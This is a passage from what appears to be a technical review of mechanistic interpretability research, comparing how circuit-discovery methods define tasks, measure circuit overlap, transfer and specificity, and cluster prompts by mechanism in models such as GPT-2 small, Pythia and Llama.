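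The measured accuracy of the core that all five conditions share depended heavily on the choice of test. In Pythia-1.4B, the largest model, it was 0.12 in the edge-level test and about 0.97 in the source-level test. The gap was smallest in Pythia-70M, at 0.22. A researcher using only the source-level test would have thought the largest model's core was nearly complete, although its edges do little by themselves.

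Generous source-level scoring did not hide differences in the earlier finding that some task variants fail to transfer, because Rai and colleagues require a circuit to work with every other node and edge ablated.

### A test with two known mechanisms

Evidence that circuits are interchangeable is convincing only if the same tests can detect when circuits are not interchangeable. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determines whether the model should copy the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the query, or ignore the rest of the prompt and give an answer memorised in training. Two prompts that differ only in the cue can have different correct answers.

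Seven of the models learned both rules. In six of them, disabling the attention heads in the upper three layers damaged copying but not recall, and disabling the MLP blocks in those layers did the reverse. Before searching for any circuits, the researchers had thus established that these six models used different components for the two rules.

Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.789 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.211, and the extra edges from one rule's circuit gave no benefit on the other. Accuracy across rules was 0.577, compared with 0.5 for guessing between the two rules' answers.

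So the procedure can detect two mechanisms when they are as separate as copying and recall. Mechanisms in a trained language model may share most of their parts, and the control doesn't show that the procedure could tell such mechanisms apart. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one model family and only one kind of variation. They also acknowledge that their circuits do not distinguish between token positions, so the transfer test would miss a difference between two bands that used the same edge at different positions. They did not look for specialisation inside a component, and they state explicitly that they are not claiming all structural variation is a phantom.

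### Two subgraphs that solve the same task

Frequency bands produced modest differences between circuits. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to make the differences as large as possible. They worked mainly with GPT-2 small and looked for sheaves, a stricter variant of circuits from *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024).

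A sheaf is a subgraph that can perform the task alone. The usual circuit test leaves corrupted values on the edges outside the subgraph, and in IOI these values still contain much of the sentence, including the information that a name should come next. The sheaf test sets those edges to zero, so the selected edges have to supply everything the task needs. A good sheaf must also be small, and the rest of the model should do the task badly without it.

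To find one, the search gives each edge $e$ an adjustable number $l_e$. The function $\sigma$ turns this number into a value between 0 and 1, which acts roughly like the probability of keeping the edge. The search then minimises a loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{fidelity}} + \lambda_c \mathcal{L}_{\text{complete}} + \frac{\lambda_s}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E}\sigma(l_e) + \frac{\lambda_o}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R}\sigma(l_e)$$

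The first term rewards correct answers from the sheaf, and the second rewards bad performance by the rest of the model. The third penalizes every edge. The last, the overlap penalty, applies only to edges in $R$, the sheaf that an earlier search found. The total penalty is up to $\lambda_s/|E|$ for an edge outside $R$ and up to $(\lambda_s + \lambda_o)/|E|$ for an edge in $R$. The new search will therefore reuse an edge from $R$ only if its benefit outweighs the larger penalty.

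For IOI, this produced two sheaves with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both chose the right name on every prompt, but they shared only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1 percent. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance, although two random selections of the same sizes would share about 46 edges. Without the penalty, two searches with different random starting points overlapped by 18.5 percent. Eight other sets of prompts, covering grammar and Python documentation, gave pairs that overlapped by 5.1 to 11.0 percent.

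The two IOI sheaves share most of their components, with a node overlap of 64.2 percent. But the sheaves contain 68 and 73 percent of all nodes, and two random selections of those sizes would overlap by about 54 percent. The node overlap is therefore little evidence of a common mechanism.

The two sheaves show that the same model contains very different subgraphs that give the right answers. It is less clear that the model uses either of them in the form the search found. A sheaf counts as correct if it ranks the right name above the wrong one, and the search can adjust more than 32,000 edges to meet that criterion. A stricter criterion reduced the variety. With a related method, Edge Pruning, the lowest overlap between two IOI circuits was 6.4 percent when the circuits only had to give correct answers, and 34 percent when they had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary.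 That still leaves a lot of variation, but part of the original result comes from the search's loose criterion.

The sheaves also don't behave like two independent routes. When the researchers removed the first sheaf's edges from the full model, accuracy fell to 46 percent, no better than guessing, even though 1,193 of the second sheaf's 1,289 edges remained. Either some of the 96 shared edges are necessary, or the second sheaf works only when the rest of the model is switched off.

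### Three edges that solve most of IOI

Chen and colleagues looked for an essential core by searching the edges common to many IOI sheaves for the smallest set that still worked. They found a chain of three edges that runs from the input to the first MLP block, then to head (10,7), and then to the output. With every other edge set to zero, the chain chose the right name 86.7 percent of the time.

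The full model stayed at 99.8 percent or higher after losing any one of the three edges, but fell to about 31 percent after losing any two. This is puzzling because the edges form a single chain, which one cut is enough to break. The damage from the second cut must involve other paths through the model.

Head (10,7) is a surprising part of any solution because Wang and colleagues classed it as a negative name mover, a head that makes the right name less likely in the intact model. The three-edge chain keeps the information that the head copies but removes the inputs that decide where it attends, so its attention should spread evenly over the prompt. If the head lowers the logit of each name it reads, "John", which occurs twice, will lose more than "Mary", which occurs once. The chain may therefore get the answer by counting how often each name occurs. If so, a subgraph can solve a task by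 a method that the model doesn't use.

Splitting IOI by name order changed which edges were necessary. When the search could not use any of the three edges, it found no sheaf above 80 percent for the mixed task, but it found accurate ones for ABBA and BABA prompts separately. The answer is always the first name in ABBA prompts and the second in BABA prompts, so a sheaf that has to handle only one order can rely on position and need not detect the repeated name. This is a simpler explanation of the result than that the two orders are different tasks.

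Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect many solutions. If each edge adds a roughly fixed amount to the logits, a circuit's effect is a sum over its edges. A large model has so many subsets of edges that some very different ones should have almost the same sum. Small differences don't change the answer when the top logit has a clear lead. If it leads by 3, for example, every logit can shift by slightly less than 1.5. However, the counting argument only shows that some circuits are close to each other. The theorem assumes that they are also close to the full model, so it makes multiple faithful circuits plausible but doesn't prove that a given model has them.

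### Why a search can return many circuits

Backup components are one possible reason two different circuits can carry out the same computation. When Wang and colleagues disabled the name mover heads, other heads compensated. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation between whole attention layers during factual recall. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures this self-repair by comparing the expected drop in the right answer's logit with the actual drop. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the remaining 0.3 is self-repair.

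The word "backup" suggests a spare part that is idle until something breaks. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts are active all along. They changed an important signal gradually instead of deleting it, and modelled the contribution of a later component $r$ as

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the signal, which ranges from 1 in the normal model, through 0 when the signal is neutral, to −1 when it is reversed. Suppose $\text{own}_r$ is 0.5 and $\gamma_r$ is −2. The component then contributes −1.5 in the normal model and +0.5 when $\lambda = 0$. It follows the same rule in both cases, although the change can look like compensation for the lost signal.

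On a true-or-false task in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, 68 of 81 later components had a reliable slope of this kind, and 52 of the slopes were negative. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads the method could test followed the rule, all with negative slopes. These results cover two narrow tasks, and the straight line holds only for strengths between −1 and 1. But they suggest that a "backup" is often a working part of the original computation rather than a spare second circuit.

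Chen and colleagues deny that backups explain their sheaves, because they think the sheaves are active in the normal model. Their test can't establish this, because it sets about 96 percent of the edges to zero, and deletion on that scale makes compensating components change their contribution. For example, Wang and colleagues found that the effect of head (10,7) on the right answer turned from negative to positive after they disabled the name movers.

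Non-identifiability is a separate problem that would remain even if no component ever compensated for another. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data can determine its parameters uniquely. Méloux, Portet and colleagues asked whether the usual tests in interpretability determine a unique explanation in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). They used networks so small that they could check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

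In that network, 85 different circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly. On average, each could be read as 536 different arrangements of logic gates. The researchers then started with two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that might carry out their intermediate steps. Both algorithms scored perfectly on the interchange test, at a total of 159 combinations of locations and value assignments.

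Even a perfect interchange score does not establish that a model uses a particular algorithm. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five. There were somewhat fewer when one network had to learn several logic gates at once, which may be closer to a language model's situation. These are toy networks without attention, and nobody can exhaustively count the interpretations of a real transformer.

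Finally, search noise comes from the method and the sample of prompts. ACDC examines the heads within a layer in numerical order, although the numbers are arbitrary. When Chen and colleagues shuffled that order for IOI, the circuits averaged 353 edges, but only 174 edges appeared in all of them. The three searches per band by Bayat Makou and colleagues are further evidence of this noise. If several edges can do the same job, ACDC removes the ones it tests first, because the others can still do it. A small change in the prompts can then alter which edges it keeps.

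The copying results best fit a mixture of search noise and non-identifiability. Removing any of the 75 circuits from the full model reduced its accuracy to less than half a percent, so no complete second route remained. The circuits seem to be different selections from one computation, with a common core and many optional edges. To show that a model has two separate routes, researchers would have to show that the behaviour survives when either one is disabled but disappears when both are.

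### What is left of the template findings

Low overlap between the circuits for two agreement prompts does not by itself show that there are two mechanisms, since two searches on identical prompts can also produce low overlap. A systematic difference between circuits is not enough either, because word frequency reliably affected the copying circuits but their function was still practically the same.

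But a new template is more likely than a rarer word to change what a model computes, because it can move the answer, change which noun controls the verb, or change the words that signal what comes next. In the copying task, prompts in every frequency band have the same layout, with the answer in the same place. The study's closest test of a new template was a version without the ten distractors, run only in Pythia-160M. The circuit for that version had an overlap of 0.54 with the standard one and scored 80 percent on standard prompts, against 83 percent on its own prompts. Here, too, a moderate structural difference had little effect on performance, but removing distractors is a mild change.

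Search noise does not explain the template clusters either, since they are real differences in how the models respond to the prompts. Transfer provides the best evidence so far on whether the mechanisms also differ. For some pairs of task variants, circuits fail to transfer in either direction, including names and letters in all three models that Rai and colleagues tested. Phantom specialisation cannot account for those pairs, because its circuits differ in structure but do transfer.

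When one circuit works on another's inputs but not the reverse, the failure is weaker evidence that the two compute different things, because the failing circuit may only lack a few edges that a slightly different search would have kept. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for rarer words scored 92.1 percent on common words, while circuits for common words scored 71.7 percent on rarer ones, probably because the circuits for rarer words are larger. The asymmetry was reversed in four of the five models on the agreement task, where circuits for rare words were not consistently larger.

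### Defining sameness by function

The model-centred definition can survive the objection if it compares what circuits do instead of which edges they contain. Let $C_X$ and $C_Y$ be the circuits found on two sets of prompts, $D_X$ and $D_Y$ the test prompts, and $f$ the faithfulness in an edge-level test. The first requirement is that each circuit can replace the other:

$$|f(C_X, D_Y) - f(C_Y, D_Y)| \le \eta_Y \quad\text{and}\quad |f(C_Y, D_X) - f(C_X, D_X)| \le \eta_X$$

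The tolerance $\eta_Y$ is the amount by which circuits from repeated searches on $Y$ differ on $Y$'s test prompts, and $\eta_X$ is the same for $X$. These tolerances keep ordinary search noise from splitting one task into two. The absolute values also exclude a circuit that performs far better than the full model when transferred. Requiring transfer in both directions makes the relation symmetric but, as with edge overlap, not necessarily transitive.

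Transfer alone is too permissive, so the second requirement is an interchange test on an intermediate step, using prompts on which different mechanisms would produce different answers. In IOI, for example, a researcher could take the signal that steers attention away from "John" in the BABA prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and insert it into the ABBA version, where "Mary" comes first. The model will still answer "Mary" if the signal means "avoid John", but will switch to "John" if it means "avoid the first name". A switch to "John" would show that the signal depends on name order, even if the same heads carry it in both prompts.

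The XOR network shows that different algorithms can pass the same interchange test, so two sets of prompts that pass count as one task only until a sharper test separates them. A failed test is more informative, provided that repeated searches have ruled out a poor circuit. The frequency bands in the copying task therefore count as one task, even though their circuits have different edges, while names and letters in IOI are the best candidates for separate tasks. Whether ABBA and BABA are one task in GPT-2 small is undecided, because transfer between them works in only one direction.

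## Do unrelated tasks use the same circuit?

A definition based on circuits can also merge tasks that people keep apart. If a model used one circuit both to add numbers and to identify an indirect object, the two would count as a single task. When researchers compare whole attention heads and MLP blocks, circuits for unrelated tasks often share many parts, and in extreme cases are identical. Circuits for unrelated tasks can be told apart at the level of single neurons, but so can circuits for different prompts for the same task.

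### Two tasks with most of their heads in common

Shared circuits first looked like good news because critics in 2023 had complained that each circuit explained only one narrow task. A separate circuit for every task would be no easier to understand than the model itself. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, responded by comparing IOI with the coloured objects task in GPT-2 Medium. The coloured objects prompt gives one solved example, then lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them.

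Both tasks require the model to choose one item from a list and copy it. Merullo and colleagues traced each circuit backwards from the output and found that coloured objects follows the familiar steps of IOI with one main change, in the second step:

1. Some heads detect a repeated word, which is now the object that the question asks about.
2. In place of inhibition heads, which mark a repeated name as one to avoid, "content gatherer" heads mark the repeated object as the one to look up.
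3. Mover heads copy the chosen colour to the output.

The two circuits share 25 of their 32 distinct heads (78 percent). Three inhibition heads and a negative mover head are only in the IOI circuit, and three content gatherers are only in the coloured-object circuit. The two tasks would count as one under almost any cut-off for overlap, but merging them would hide an important difference in performance. The model gets every IOI prompt right but only 49.6 percent of the coloured-object prompts.

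An intervention provides better evidence than overlap alone that the shared heads do the same job in both tasks. On the coloured-objects task, the inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all three colours. The researchers forced these heads and the negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours, which raised accuracy to 93.7 percent. The rise is not very surprising, because the intervention in effect marked the wrong colours for the model. But the mover heads, which the researchers had not intervened on, also paid less attention to the wrong colours, as they would if the heads interacted the way they do in the IOI circuit.

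Other tasks had much less in common with IOI. The IOI circuit included only 3 of the 18 components in the greater-than circuit and 4 of the 16 in the circuit for naming a country's capital. The overlap between IOI and coloured objects also shrank in larger models. In GPT-2 XL, the two tasks shared none of their ten most important heads, although several of the IOI heads still acted as mover heads on both.

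### Consistency, necessity and specificity

Two tasks may share a component because they use the same algorithm, or because the model needs that component for everything. Michael Li and Nishant Subramani tried to distinguish these cases in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. They used six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and the easy and hard sets of school science questions from the ARC benchmark. They studied five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, each with at most 4 billion parameters.

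For each of 1,000 prompts per task, Li and Subramani took the highest-scoring 10 percent of units as the prompt's circuit $C_i$. The units were either whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) or single neurons inside the MLP blocks. The task's circuit $S$ contains every unit that appears in at least half of these prompt circuits.

Consistency is the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit:

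$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

If a prompt's circuit has 70 components and 60 of them are in $S$, its reuse is 60 / 70, or 86 percent.

Necessity compares the damage from disabling $S$ with the damage from disabling a random set $R$ outside the circuit, of the same size and with the same mix of heads and MLP blocks:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}(R) - \text{acc}(S)}{\text{acc}(\varnothing)}$$

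Here acc is the model's accuracy after the researchers set the outputs of the given units to zero, and acc(∅) is the intact model's accuracy. A necessity of zero means removing the circuit lowers accuracy no more than removing a random set of units.

Specificity compares a task's own circuit with the circuits of the other five tasks. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the drop in accuracy on task $A$ after disabling the circuit for task $B$, the specificity gap is

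$$g_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B.$$

Suppose performance on addition drops by 60 points when the addition circuit is removed, and by 58 points on average when another task's circuit is removed instead. The difference is only 2 points, so the "addition circuit" is barely specific to addition.

The researchers scored units with EAP-IG and with relevance patching (RelP), which uses a modified gradient to approximate the effect of patching more closely.

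| Units and scoring method | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

With EAP-IG, component circuits are consistent and usually necessary, but removing another task's circuit harms performance on a task almost as much as removing its own. Removing a neuron circuit harms its own task much more than other tasks, but less than 4 percent of a typical prompt's neuron circuit recurs in at least half of the other prompts' circuits. Replacing the units' outputs with average values instead of zero gave the same pattern.

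The RelP result for components is weaker evidence of sharing. Disabling its circuits did only slightly more damage than disabling random sets of components, so there was little damage that could have been specific to a task. Some neuron circuits are exceptions too. For example, disabling the one for IOI did not change accuracy on IOI.

### Why the component circuits look alike

Most of the shared components are MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components. Of these, 14 were MLP blocks, which make up only about 4 percent of the model's components. One of the three shared attention heads mostly attends to the marker at the start of the text. Another attends to the tokens the task depends on, such as the digits in addition and the names in IOI.

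Two tasks can depend on the same MLP block while using different neurons in it, much as Nikankin and colleagues found for arithmetic operations. This would explain why the tasks overlap when compared by block but separate when compared by neuron. It also limits what Li and Subramani's results imply about the 78 percent overlap in GPT-2 Medium, because that figure covers only attention heads and so can't come from shared MLP blocks.

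In the Gemma 2 models, the circuits are so large that they almost have to overlap heavily. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and its addition circuit consists of 24 of them and nothing else. Any two circuits made of 24 of these blocks must share at least 22, an overlap of 22 / 26, or 0.85. The circuits for IOI and Boolean logic were identical, which probably reflects the number of components the researchers kept more than how the model solves either task.

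This doesn't explain the lack of specificity in the other models. In the Llama and Qwen models, the circuits for two tasks overlapped by only about 0.4 on average, but the mean specificity gap was no more than 2.7 points with EAP-IG. Disabling a large share of the common components may break the model for every task. The test therefore shows that the tasks depend on many of the same components, but it doesn't show that those components compute the same thing for each task.

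The scoring method also affected the component circuits more than the task did. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had a mean overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had a mean overlap of 0.56. This is partly because EAP-IG selected far more MLP blocks than RelP did in the Gemma models.

### Related operations

Some human-defined tasks are built from one another, so one would hope their circuits overlap somewhat. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) trained a small 58-million-parameter transformer on ten operations that edit a string of symbols. For each operation, they searched for the smallest set of activations (single numbers in the outputs of the attention and MLP modules) that reproduced the model's behaviour.

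Most pairs of circuits overlapped by 0.20 to 0.30, whereas random selections of the same size would overlap by about 0.09. Circuits for related operations overlapped more. Those for reversing a string, swapping its first and last symbols, and moving its first symbol to the end overlapped by 0.36 to 0.42.

The copying circuit is a further case in which overlap poorly predicts transfer.

| Operation | Overlap with copying circuit | Accuracy of its circuit on copying | Accuracy of copying circuit on it |
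|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the whole string | 0.27 | 90% | 0% |
| Repeat the last symbol | 0.39 | 83% | 0% |
| Swap first and last symbols | 0.37 | 65% | 16% |
| Move first symbol to the end | 0.36 | 16% | 1% |
| Reverse the string | 0.34 | 0% | 10% |

The circuit for repeating a string has the lowest overlap with the copying circuit but is the best of the five at copying. The reversal circuit has a higher overlap but can't copy at all. A rule based on overlap would therefore group copying with reversal before repetition. Grouping by transfer makes more sense, since the circuits for some larger operations can also do the copying those operations involve.

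Mondorf and colleagues also combined circuits. The circuit for repeating the whole string got 6 percent right when the task was to repeat only the last symbol, and the circuit for reversing it got 0 percent, but the two combined got 78 percent. This suggests that the circuits contain parts the model can use for more than one operation. The researchers tested only a small model on one artificial dataset, which they chose because its operations are related, so the result may not carry over to large language models.

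### How the grain changes the number of tasks

These results show how much the choice of unit, already a problem for defining a task, can change the number of tasks. If we count by components, IOI and Boolean logic are one task in Gemma 2 2B, although people see them as very different. If we count by neurons, most of the six tasks no longer count as single tasks, and the number also depends on an arbitrary threshold. When Li and Subramani required a neuron to appear in 85 percent of the prompts' circuits instead of half, almost none qualified.

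The two sets of ARC questions are an exception. Their neuron circuits overlapped by 0.35 to 0.56, while no other pair of tasks exceeded 0.19. The sets come from the same benchmark and differ mainly in difficulty, so the fine-grained comparison supports merging two tasks that people label separately.

Features may be a better unit. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's internal state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature represents a single concept. Li and Subramani repeated their tests on Gemma 2 2B with a published dictionary of 425,984 features.

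| Unit in Gemma 2 2B | Reuse | Specificity gap, as a share of baseline accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Components | 91–100% across tasks | −0.2% |
| Neurons | 9.4% on average | 29.7% |
| Features | 17.3% on average | 28.3% |

The feature circuits were about a tenth the size of the neuron circuits but otherwise behaved much like them. Most of the gain in reuse came from addition, where it rose from 4 to 41 percent. A dictionary with four times as many features did not improve reuse on the three tasks the researchers checked.

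Results on IOI may explain why circuits of such small units vary so much. Disabling the 256 features shared by at least half of the IOI prompts left the model's accuracy at 100 percent. Disabling each prompt's own top features instead cut the probability of the right name by a factor of more than 100,000. The researchers conclude that the shared features represent the prompt template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. A prompt about Mary and a prompt about Daniel may well need different features even if the model follows the same steps. If so, low reuse of units this small can reflect a change of content, and splitting the task would be a mistake.

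### Edges, directions and a baseline for shared machinery

Comparing edges may be a useful compromise, because two circuits can contain the same MLP blocks but connect them differently. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* compares circuits for ten tasks, including IOI, agreement and greater-than, in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Every circuit included every MLP block, but the median edge overlap between two tasks was 0.11. Related tasks overlapped more, with 0.43 between naming a country's capital and naming the country from its capital, and an average of 0.27 among IOI, coloured objects and entity tracking.

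However, the ten-task study also found low overlap for most pairs of tasks when comparing whole components, so unrelated tasks don't always share a circuit even at this coarser level. This conflicts with Li and Subramani's result, possibly because the researchers chose the circuits differently. The node circuits in the ten-task study contained around a quarter of the model, so the MLP blocks were a small minority among hundreds of heads. Li and Subramani kept fewer components and favoured those that recur across prompts.

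Another option is to divide each head into directions, like the channels that Franco and colleagues used to trace signals. *Beyond Components* (2025) reports that head (9,6) contains separate directions for separating meanings, marking important entities and starting a sequence. Two tasks could therefore use the same head but different directions within it. Directions would be a better unit for defining tasks only if they recurred across prompts and were specific to a task. Franco and colleagues did not test task specificity in their IOI experiments.

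Researchers could also keep the coarse unit and subtract whatever all tasks share, but simple subtraction has worked poorly. In the ten-task study, removing the shared network lowered the median edge overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10. Li and Subramani split each pair of component circuits into a shared core and the parts unique to each task. Removing the unique parts usually hurt other tasks as much as the task they came from. Addition was the one clear exception, where removing the unique components reduced accuracy by 95 percent on addition and by 25 percent on other tasks.

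A more careful test is whether two tasks use a unit in the same way. Zhang and colleagues check this in GPT-2 small. For each task, they find the main directions in which the gradient for a unit's weights varies across prompts, and then compare these directions between tasks. They call a match significant if it exceeds 95 percent of matches between random directions. They then weight the match by the unit's importance to both tasks, and classify each unit as universal, shared within a family of tasks, or specific to one task.

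The method classified nine heads in the first three layers as universal, and together they improved the model's preference for the right answer on all twelve tasks tested. It classified seven units as specific to IOI, six of them from the 2022 circuit, and this group helped only on IOI. However, two units assigned to subject–verb agreement helped more on two gender tasks than on any agreement task. The researchers supplied the candidate task families, so the method still needs people to propose which tasks might belong together.

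This kind of baseline can also reveal sharing that separate searches miss. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (Zheng and Shi, 2026) studies an error in Llama-3.1-8B. After reading "The capital of Japan is Tokyo", the model is more likely to give "Tokyo" as the capital of China in the next sentence. Zheng and Shi searched for the heads behind this error separately for 19 relations, such as country and capital, and found different sets of 80 heads.

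But many of the same heads recurred across searches. A single set found on a mixture of relations corrected the error about as well as the sets found for each relation, with a mean recovery of 1.46 against 1.40, where 1 means that the harm from the misleading sentence is fully undone. Recovery was only 0.08 with heads that rarely recurred. A set still worked best on the relation it was found for, and somewhat better on related relations than on unrelated ones. The 19 relations therefore seem to use variations of one mechanism, and comparing the sets without checking for a core of shared heads would have made them seem more separate than they are.

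## How can prompts be grouped by the mechanism they engage?

Researchers can group prompts by mechanism by recording what the model does on each prompt and clustering the records, without using task or template labels. Rai and colleagues propose adding a grouping step to the usual workflow, an approach they call data-driven circuit discovery (DCD). The researcher first divides the dataset into groups, then runs an ordinary circuit search, such as EAP-IG, on each group. DCD does not specify how to form the groups. The version Rai and colleagues tested, DCD-Cluster, separates different tasks cleanly but is much less reliable at separating prompts within a task.

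### From attribution scores to groups

DCD-Cluster uses the same scores as the usual workflow but sorts the prompts before averaging:

1. It scores every edge on every prompt with EAP-IG. Each prompt then has a list of about 32,000 numbers in GPT-2 small, or about a million in Llama-3.1-8B.
2. For each prompt, it keeps the smallest set of edges that holds 99 percent of the total attribution, and marks every edge as in or out.
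3. It compresses each list of marks to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the prompts differ most.
4. It runs k-means on the compressed lists. This algorithm places K centres, assigns each prompt to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its prompts, and repeats until the groups settle.
5. It finds one circuit for each group.

Rai and colleagues then tested each circuit on held-out prompts and compared the results with circuits from random groups of the same sizes.

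The second step ignores the sign of a score. Suppose a prompt has five edges with scores of 60, −30, 9.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Their sizes add up to 100, and the first three account for 99.5, so the step keeps those three. The step prevents a few very large scores from dominating the comparison. But an edge that helps on one prompt and hurts on another gets the same mark on both, and averaging also hides this kind of difference. Rai and colleagues report similar results without this step.

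To choose K, they used the gap statistic:

$$\text{Gap}(K) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\log W_K^{(b)} - \log W_K$$

$W_K$ measures how spread out the prompts are within their groups when there are K groups. $W_K^{(b)}$ is the same measure for one of B = 20 artificial datasets whose points are scattered evenly over the same region. A large gap means the real prompts form much tighter groups than structureless data would. The rule picks the smallest K whose gap is at least as large as the gap for K + 1 minus a margin for sampling error.

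Rai and colleagues applied this rule to datasets that mixed several tasks. The rule failed on datasets that mixed variants of one task, returning a median of 10 groups when there were only two or three variants, so they set K to the number of variants for those datasets. The within-task results therefore show what clustering can recover when someone supplies the number of groups.

### What the groups contain

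In the mixed-task datasets, each group (7 in GPT-2 small, 7 in Qwen and 11 in Llama) contained prompts from only one task. The circuits for these groups mostly worked only on their own task. In GPT-2 small, for instance, the sequence-completion circuits scored near zero on almost all IOI prompts. The random groups mixed the tasks, and their circuits worked on both.

This is an easy test, because prompts for different tasks also look different. An algorithm that only counted words could probably tell IOI sentences from lists of boxes, and comparison with random groups doesn't rule out that the clusters reflect only such differences in wording. Clustering the prompts by their text alone would be a more demanding baseline.

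The IOI variants are better evidence that the groups depend on the model. In GPT-2 small, the groups roughly follow name order, and passive prompts ("John was given a drink by") are spread across all of them. In Qwen and Llama, ABBA and BABA prompts share a group, while the passive prompts mostly form another. All three models received the same kinds of prompt, so differences in the text can't explain the different groupings. The GPT-2 result matches the ABBA and BABA clusters that Franco and colleagues found with ACC++.

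The groups can also be compared with the results of the transfer tests.

| Variants | Model | Do the groups separate them? | Do their circuits transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI with names or letters | All three | Completely | Neither way |
| IOI in ABBA or BABA order | GPT-2 small | Mostly | One way |
| IOI in ABBA or BABA order | Llama | No | One way |
| IOI in ABBA or BABA order | Qwen | No | Both ways |
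| Box lists with commas or full stops | Qwen | No | One way |
| Sums of two or three numbers | Llama | Completely | Both ways |

A clean split between clusters need not mean that the prompts engage two mechanisms. The clustering separated sums of two numbers from sums of three without an error, but the circuits for the two kinds of sum are interchangeable, since both score 0.93 on sums of two numbers and 0.90 on sums of three. K was set to two, so k-means had to divide the prompts somewhere, and how many numbers they contained was evidently the most prominent difference in the scores it used. The edges differed even though the function was the same, as with rare and common words in the copying task.

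The box lists show the opposite. Qwen's circuit for lists with full stops scored only 0.53 on lists with commas, compared with 1.10 for the comma circuit. The transfer probably failed because the search had returned a poor circuit, not because the two kinds of list use separate mechanisms. The full-stop circuit scored only 0.45 on its own prompts, and each group contained the two kinds of list in equal numbers.

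### What the groups' circuits explain

Rai and colleagues looked most closely at the seven pairs of variants for which neither variant's circuit transfers to the other. The clustering separated the two variants in all seven pairs. All of the IOI prompts and 87 to 99 percent of the entity-binding prompts fell into groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50 percent under random assignment. Of the 13 variants involved, 11 formed a group of their own. The other two, questions about the third and fourth boxes in Qwen, were spread over several groups.

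The circuits from these groups gave weaker results. If the groups capture two mechanisms, one circuit should work only on variant A and another only on variant B. Rai and colleagues found this two-block pattern clearly in four of the seven pairs and a weaker, lopsided version in a fifth. Random groups also produced a boundary in two of the seven, presumably because circuits found on small random samples differ by chance.

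Four against two is a small difference. If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a lead this large about 30 percent of the time, by Fisher's exact test. Even that estimate is generous, because the test treats the pairs as independent and some share a model and a variant. For the other 129 pairs, the clusters' circuits were not consistently more structured than the random ones. So there is good evidence that DCD-Cluster finds differences in attribution scores between variants, but little evidence so far that its groups predict what a circuit will explain.

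### Earlier searches in ordinary text

DCD-Cluster starts from prompts that people wrote for known tasks, whereas earlier methods looked for groups in ordinary text. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud and colleagues (2023) suggested that language models learn many separate skills, called quanta. To find these skills, they computed a gradient for each token in a text, which measures how a small change to each of the model's parameters would affect its error on that token. They then compared the gradients, because if the model uses the same module to predict two tokens, the gradients for that module's parameters should be similar.

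They scaled each gradient $g_i$ to length 1, written $\hat g_i$, and measured the similarity of two tokens as

$$1 - \frac{\arccos(\hat g_i \cdot \hat g_j)}{\pi}.$$

This similarity score is 1 for gradients that point the same way, 0.5 for gradients at right angles and 0 for opposite ones. Michaud and colleagues clustered 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted correctly with more than 90 percent confidence into 400 groups. One group involved continuing a numbered sequence, and its correct answers were different numbers. In most groups, however, the correct answer was always the same token. The researchers inspected these groups and judged that, within each one, the token usually followed for a common reason.

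Michaud and colleagues also tried the method on a small network trained on 500 artificial subtasks, where they knew which examples belonged together. On average, gradients were more similar within a subtask than between subtasks. But the subtask frequencies followed a power law with an exponent of −1.4, while the sizes of the groups the method found gave an exponent of about −1.1. They called the method "neither very principled nor scalable". They also thought the clustering's assumption that each prediction depends on a single skill was probably unrealistic.

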